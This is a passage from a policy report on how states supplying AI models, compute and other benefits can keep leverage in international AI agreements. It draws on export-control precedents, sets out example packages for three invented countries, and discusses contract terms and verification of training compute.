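Airliners are harder still. China's C919 entered service in 2023 with an engine made by a Franco-American company. When the US government suspended exports of the engine for several weeks in 2025, China had no certified replacement. The suspension ended during a trade truce in which China eased its own restrictions on rare earths, metals used in many magnets and electronics. A supplier with no rival in one product may still depend on its customer for another.

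| Technology | Main substitute | How fast leverage fell | What the supplier could still withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | PGP and other freely copied software | At once for determined users, with the main American rule change 8½ years later | Services for foreign governments |
| Fast computers | Clusters of ordinary machines | Thresholds rose repeatedly from 1996 | The fastest machines |
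| Images of Israel | French, South Korean and other satellites | About 8 years from better foreign images to the new limit | The sharpest images, and prompt new ones |
| Armed drones | Chinese, then Turkish drones | 6 years from the peak of Chinese sales to looser American rules | The most capable drones |
| Jet engines | Domestic engines, after long delays | About 30 years for Chinese fighters | Engines for airliners |

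In the encryption, imagery and drone cases, the rules changed years after a substitute became available. So a supplier will overestimate its leverage if it judges by what its own law still restricts. A government negotiating an AI agreement should check what the other state can download or buy that month.

### Copying compared with rival supply

PGP and the Turkish drone both offered a way around American restrictions. Each PGP user could make copies for other people at almost no cost, so nobody would have lost the program even if Zimmermann had stopped work. But a Turkish drone has to come from a factory, and its manufacturer can run short, raise its price, set its own conditions or come under pressure from another government.

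Open-weight models involve both, because a state keeps the copies it has already made but needs a developer to publish the next model. The table shows what each is worth in the worked example if every developer stops publishing, assuming the total value of AI stays at $1 billion a year and nobody improves the old models.

| Time since the last open release | Yearly value from copies already made | Yearly value lost without new releases |
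|---|---|---|
| None | $911 million | $0 |
| 1 year | $779 million | $132 million |
| 5 years | $461 million | $450 million |

The country's copies of free models protect it well for the first year. After five years it has lost about half of the value that free models gave it, and nearly all of that loss comes from closed models having improved. The encryption case is therefore a good guide to a sudden cutoff, while the drone case is a better guide to a long agreement, in which the state has to ask who will supply the next model and on what terms.

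Rival supply is also the part the American government can influence. Sanctions on a Chinese developer might slow its next release, though Chang Guang's record suggests they might not. Better American open-weight models could win users from it, as Turkey won customers from China. Neither measure would affect a model that a ministry has already downloaded.

### Where the comparisons fail

PGP ran on an ordinary home computer, whereas Kimi K3 needs at least eight advanced chips. A country without those chips can download the model but cannot run it. Relying on the history of encryption would therefore overstate how much leverage a supplier loses when someone publishes a large model, though that history is a fairly good guide for a small model that runs on a clinic's computer.

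Encryption also reaches a point where it is good enough, because once nobody can break a message, a longer key adds almost nothing. Language models keep improving from month to month, and the improvement is valuable for software or cyber defence. The comparison with encryption therefore works for translation, where last year's model may be adequate, but it works badly for a security team trying to stay ahead of attackers who have this year's model.

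Comparisons with drones and satellite images err in the opposite direction, because they overstate the supplier's leverage. A drone needs spare parts and ammunition, so its supplier keeps some leverage after the sale. An old image can't show where an army is today, so the buyer must keep buying new ones. Published weights don't require parts or permission, and nobody can recall them. A state with its own servers and staff therefore depends less on its model supplier than Jordan did on its drone supplier.

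The United States restricted these technologies mainly to protect a military advantage or to keep something hidden. Unlike the supplier in an access bargain, it seldom offered them in return for a promise not to build them. The cases therefore offer evidence about whether a supplier can exclude a buyer, but little evidence about whether a buyer would accept inspections or limits on research to avoid exclusion.

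### What the cases predict for models and chips

PGP is the closest precedent for published weights. If weights follow the same pattern, a supplier permanently loses its leverage over any version it publishes. Restrictions might still delay people who use only the software they are given, but they won't work against a government that has any reason to download the weights.

Hosted models are more like satellite images. The supplier can withhold the newest models from ordinary customers within a day, and it will probably keep attracting buyers even after a rival offers something cheaper, as American drone makers did. Its leverage over a particular state lasts only until that state finds another host or a good enough free model. If the supplier often threatens to withhold access, more states will look for these alternatives.

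The jet engine case suggests that leverage over chips will last, while the computer case suggests that it will fade. A state needs thousands of the most advanced chips to train a frontier model, and few companies have the skill to manufacture them, as with turbine blades. Running a finished model is closer to the cluster problem that American officials described in 2002, because a buyer can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. By the earlier estimate, sixteen of Huawei's 950DT chips have as much memory as eight of Nvidia's B300s. Leverage over training should therefore outlast leverage over inference, although Huawei's small output protects both for now. A large rise in Huawei's exports would be the clearest sign that this protection was ending.

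None of these predictions deserves much confidence by itself. The five cases are well known partly because of how they turned out, and the jet engine was included because it had the opposite outcome. Even if they were a random sample in which four out of five suppliers had lost most of their leverage, the 95% confidence interval for the true proportion would be 28% to 99%. All five cases also centre on the United States, and four began when it had few serious competitors.

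The cases are better evidence of how leverage disappears than of how often or how quickly it does. They support treating published weights, hosted services and chips separately, as the calculations already do. They give no reason to change the lag or the growth rate in the formula. If a government's own tests show that free models can't yet protect its power company, it should trust those results over the precedent of PGP.

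## Choosing benefits that keep their value

A supplier can't withhold a model that a state has already downloaded, so it has to build its offer from other benefits. It should ask three questions about each one:

- Can the supplier withhold it from states that don't sign?
- Does the recipient need a continuing supply?
- Would the recipient struggle to find a free or cheap substitute?

Continuing supply matters because a state that has received everything at the start has little reason to keep its promises afterwards.

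| Benefit | Can the supplier withhold it? | Does the recipient need a continuing supply? | Is it hard to replace cheaply? | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted frontier models | Yes | Yes | For software and cyber defence, but rarely for routine work | Strong for some users |
| Inference compute | Yes, if the state rents it | Yes | Partly, because many companies sell it | Fairly strong |
| Electricity | Only if the supplier controls the power line | Yes | Depends on the country | Weak |
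| Early access to security fixes | For a few months per flaw | Yes | Yes, until other models find the same flaws | Strong but may fade |
| Evaluation staff | Yes | Yes, if they are visitors | Yes, where engineers are scarce | Modest |
| Local-language data | Not after publication | No | Often | None |
| Money | Yes | Yes, if paid yearly | Yes, unless a rival pays too | Strong |
| Continued access if free releases stop | Yes | Yes | Yes, increasingly so after the last release | Strong, if the terms are fixed |

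### Why the verdicts differ

Hosted frontier models do well on all three questions for a software company or a cyber agency, but a translator can usually manage with a free model. The June suspension showed that the supplier can withhold hosted models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order gave the company no specific details of the security concern.

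Inference compute has recently become harder to replace. TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* reports that the price of renting an Nvidia B200 without a long contract rose by 28% between May and November 2026. The recipient also needs to be able to leave. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends workloads that users can move between data centres, and contracts that protect their data and model weights. The supplier loses some leverage this way, but a government that can't move its tax system elsewhere may not dare to use the service.

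Electricity is far more useful for development than for bargaining. A supplier that pays for a power station can't take it back, and few suppliers would cut a power line that also serves hospitals. Cheap power also does little to create an AI industry. Lokshin (2026), in *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, modelled the cost of computing in 85 countries for the World Bank. Hardware made up about 90% of the cost and was priced globally, so production costs differed by only 12% to 20% between countries. Kyrgyzstan was the cheapest potential producer but had only 5 megawatts of data centres.

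Public disclosure limits how long early access to security fixes can last. Anthropic notes that the software industry usually discloses a flaw 90 days after finding it, or about 45 days after a patch becomes available if that comes first. Before disclosure, a supplier can warn signatories' power companies and hospitals early and help them prepare. It shouldn't delay the patch itself for other countries, because attackers could use an unpatched computer abroad to reach a signatory's network.

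The ability to find such flaws is also spreading. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organisations would be able to search their software with Mythos Preview, beyond the roughly 50 early partners. The company expected many rivals to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. For most poorer countries, though, even the existing programme would be a new benefit. Of the 14 countries that ComplexDiscovery lists for the expansion, only India is not high-income. Anthropic also found that checking and repairing flaws now takes longer than finding them, so a package should include engineers to install the patches.

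A supplier can send evaluators to test models on a ministry's own files, and recall them if the state breaks the agreement. Training local people is better for development but gives the supplier less leverage, because they keep their skills even if the state breaks the agreement. They may also emigrate. Dennis and colleagues cite a 2022 estimate that only a fifth of AI researchers trained in India stayed there.

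Local-language data gives a supplier no leverage once anyone can download it. ICT4Peace (2026) recommends treating language and data resources as public goods, which is good advice for a donor. A supplier could keep the data private to preserve its leverage, but that would withhold Ugandan speech from Ugandan developers. It would do better to publish the data and attach conditions to next year's collection grant.

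Money keeps its value no matter how good free models become, provided the supplier pays it in instalments. It is also a useful standard for judging the other benefits in the package. If a state would rather have $5 million than computing time that costs the supplier $10 million, the supplier should pay cash.

A promise of continued access protects a country if free releases of AI models end. Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues urge the G7, a group of large, rich democracies, to create enforceable guarantees of safe and durable access to computing power, data, models and platforms (*Reducing Global Imbalances in AI*, 2026). If the G7 gave this guarantee to every country, poorer states would be more secure, but nobody could use it to reward countries for signing an agreement.

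### Packages for three states

The right mix of benefits depends on what a country already has. The table below shows what the best models would be worth to each of three invented countries in a year, in millions of dollars.

| | Energy exporter | Low-income state | Software exporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it has | Power and a data centre with room for 10,000 chips | Little reliable power and no data centres | 300,000 developers but few chips |
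| Routine uses | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| Software tasks | 150 | 10 | 1,500 |
| Frontier-only uses, with a seven-month lag | 50 | 5 | 100 |

**The energy exporter** needs chips, cheap loans and customers. Lokshin estimates that a local company paying ten percentage points more for finance than a large Western one spends about $0.29 more per chip-hour. For 10,000 chips running constantly, a loan guarantee that closed this gap would save about $25 million a year. Lokshin also finds that distrust among buyers in rich countries wipes out nearly all the export potential of low-cost developing countries. The supplier's government could therefore promise to buy some of the computing power. We assume this would bring in $20 million a year in profit. The chips should arrive in yearly batches, and the cyber agency should get restricted models.

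The supplier would have to lend much more than before. Dennis and colleagues report that the US export credit agency authorised nearly $8 million for AI purchases between January 2020 and September 2023. The 10,000 chips alone would cost about $400 million.

**The low-income state** should ask for hosted inference and money. The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* argues that heavily indebted governments can't spend much on AI industrial policy, and that using existing AI is a more realistic opportunity. For example, the supplier could pay for a million people to process 10,000 tokens each a day, which is worth $13 million a year at Kimi K3.1 Pro's price. The supplier could also give $20 million in cash for internet connections, backup power and local-language work, and send a few evaluators.

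**The software exporter** needs the best coding models and the computing power to use them heavily. If each developer's coding agents process 2 million tokens per working day, credits covering that use would be worth $84 million a year at the earlier hosted price for K3. The state should be able to spend the credits on open or closed models. It should also insist on continued access, since its exports would suffer most if free releases stopped.

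The next table shows what happens if the lag falls from seven months to two. It uses the growth rates from the worked example, 10% a year for routine uses and 44% for software. It also assumes that new frontier-only tasks appear at a steady rate and that free models can do each one after the lag. The value of this work therefore falls to two-sevenths of its earlier level.

| Yearly value, $ million | Better models, 7-month lag | Better models, 2-month lag | Other benefits | Total, 7-month lag | Total, 2-month lag |
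|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy exporter | 95 | 28 | 45 | 140 | 73 |
| Low-income state | 12 | 4 | 33 | 45 | 37 |
| Software exporter | 409 | 123 | 84 | 493 | 207 |

The low-income state's package loses only 19% of its value, because most of that value didn't come from better models. The supplier could drop general frontier access and spend the savings on connections. The energy exporter's package loses 48%, and chips and finance would make up most of what remains. The supplier would therefore have to rely more on benefits that could also help the state train its own models.

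The software exporter's package loses 58% of its value, and the supplier could no longer expect the country to accept costly limits for model access alone. But the promise of continued access, which is not in the table, becomes more valuable. With a seven-month lag, losing new free models for a year would cost the country's software sector $371 million a year. With a two-month lag, it would cost $431 million, because the sector would have been getting more from free models before they stopped. If the chance of such a stop is 10%, the promise is worth $37 million in the first case and $43 million in the second.

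### Writing the terms

A contract shouldn't tie guaranteed access to one model. If free models are seven months behind, they will match today's best model in seven months, and a five-year guarantee of access to that model will add nothing for the remaining 53 months. If the lag is two months, the guarantee will add nothing for the last 58 months.

"Best available" is better, but the contract has to specify who the model is available to. The state could ask for the best model that any foreign customer can use, even if only selected customers have access. It should also get the next-best model at once if the supplier suspends the best one. Anthropic's older models kept working during the June suspension, so this fallback would have had some value. A hospital that has tested one version carefully may not want it to change overnight, so the supplier should keep old versions running for perhaps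 a year.

Supplying everything in advance protects the recipient state but gives up the supplier's leverage, while yearly supply does the opposite. As a compromise, the supplier could deposit a year's funding with a third party, which releases it in quarterly instalments if inspectors find no serious breach. If the supplier withdraws without showing a breach, the recipient state gets the rest of the deposit and can buy computing power elsewhere.

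Price caps need different rules for chips and tokens. The B200's short-term rental price rose by 28% and the price of 24-month contracts rose by 14%, so a state that signed a long contract in May would have avoided the increase. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $10.85 an hour for a B300 in late November, more than three times the highest rental price used earlier in this report. At that price, sixteen chips would cost $1.5 million a year instead of $420,000. The two hourly prices may be for different kinds of rental, so the contract must also name the price index it uses.

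The token price for a given level of performance usually falls. Gomes cites Epoch AI's finding that it fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Even at the slowest rate, a fixed cap would be nine times the market price after a year. The state should pay the cap or the supplier's lowest price for other customers, whichever is lower.

Finally, the agreement needs a review clause for when a comparable open model appears. Public benchmarks would trigger the review too early, since open models do worse on private ones. The two sides could each choose half of a secret set of tasks from the state's own work and replace them every year. A review would start when an open model that the state can run completes 90% as many tasks as the hosted one.

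The supplier would then have three months to replace the lost value with money, computing power or a better model. If it didn't, the state could drop the commercial conditions. The safety inspections should continue even then, because otherwise a single open release could undo the agreement. A state might reasonably refuse to continue them unless the supplier also guaranteed a minimum payment for as long as they lasted.

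### How packages fail

Unused credits are the easiest warning to spot. Telecompaper's *Half of South Korea's government-backed GPUs remain unused* reports that only 51.8% of the 10,104 AI chips the government had allocated were in use in September, which left about 4,900 idle even though the country has plenty of engineers. Some of the 215 projects may have been starting up, so one month's figure doesn't prove failure. A supplier that saw similarly low use for six months should ask whether users lack staff, data or permission to use the chips, and offer whatever is missing instead.

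A state that switches to downloaded models can look like one that is leaving its credits unused, because use of the hosted service falls in both cases. But when a state switches, its total AI use stays level or rises. If it switches only for translation, it is probably just saving money. If its programmers and cyber agency switch too, the guarantee has lost most of its value, and the supplier should expect the state to ask for new terms or stop complying.

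**Conditions can lapse** without anyone announcing it. Officials postpone an inspection, accept a late report or keep renewing a temporary waiver. The unpublished reviews of the limit on images of Israel are a precedent. To make such lapses visible, the parties could publish how many inspections they planned, completed and cancelled each year.

A country can accept a rival package, such as WAICO training courses, and still keep its promises to a Western supplier. The supplier should worry when a second contract conflicts with the first, for example by bringing in chips the inspectors can't see. It should require the state to disclose second contracts but not forbid them all, since a second source also protects the state from an unreliable supplier.

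### Does supplying compute help a state break the agreement?

Working together at 40% of their top speed, the energy exporter's 10,000 chips could pass the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 28 hours and reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 12 days. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* treats access to advanced chips for training and large-scale inference as a key incentive to join, so the supplier would be rewarding the exporter for limiting its AI development by giving it the chips it would need to break those limits.

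The problem is much smaller for the other two states, which would get hosted services. Dennis and colleagues distinguish cloud services that give customers direct control of virtual hardware from those that offer ready-made tools. Customers who can only send requests to a finished model can't use the chips that run it to train another one, although they could collect its answers and use them to distill it elsewhere.

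If the supplier does rent out whole servers, it can classify the work they do. Dennis and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could use this classification to check that nobody is training a high-risk model. Large training runs usually keep many chips exchanging data for days or weeks, whereas inference for ordinary users rises and falls with demand. The supplier can stop any forbidden run it finds.

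*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that when a state owns its AI chips, inspectors may need to locate them before they can check much else. One proposal is that inspectors could then send a cryptographic puzzle to random chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared training run. Delivering the chips in batches would also limit the damage from undeclared training, since 2,500 chips would need about 47 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP.

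A treaty can't yet rely on any of this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that chips that measure their own use, cryptographic proof that training followed the rules, and controls built into hardware don't yet exist at the standard governance would require. Classification is unproven against a state that is trying to hide its training, for example by splitting a run between several cloud companies. Some post-training is also hard to classify because it spends much of its time generating answers, which looks a lot like inference.

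A state might also break the agreement suddenly. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* acknowledges that this may be easier when an agreement only verifies what chips are doing. Inspectors might not detect the energy exporter's forbidden run until its second day, after it had passed 10²⁴ FLOP. Before the first large batch is delivered, the supplier and the state could hire a team to hide a harmless training run in the data centre and measure how long the inspectors take to find it.
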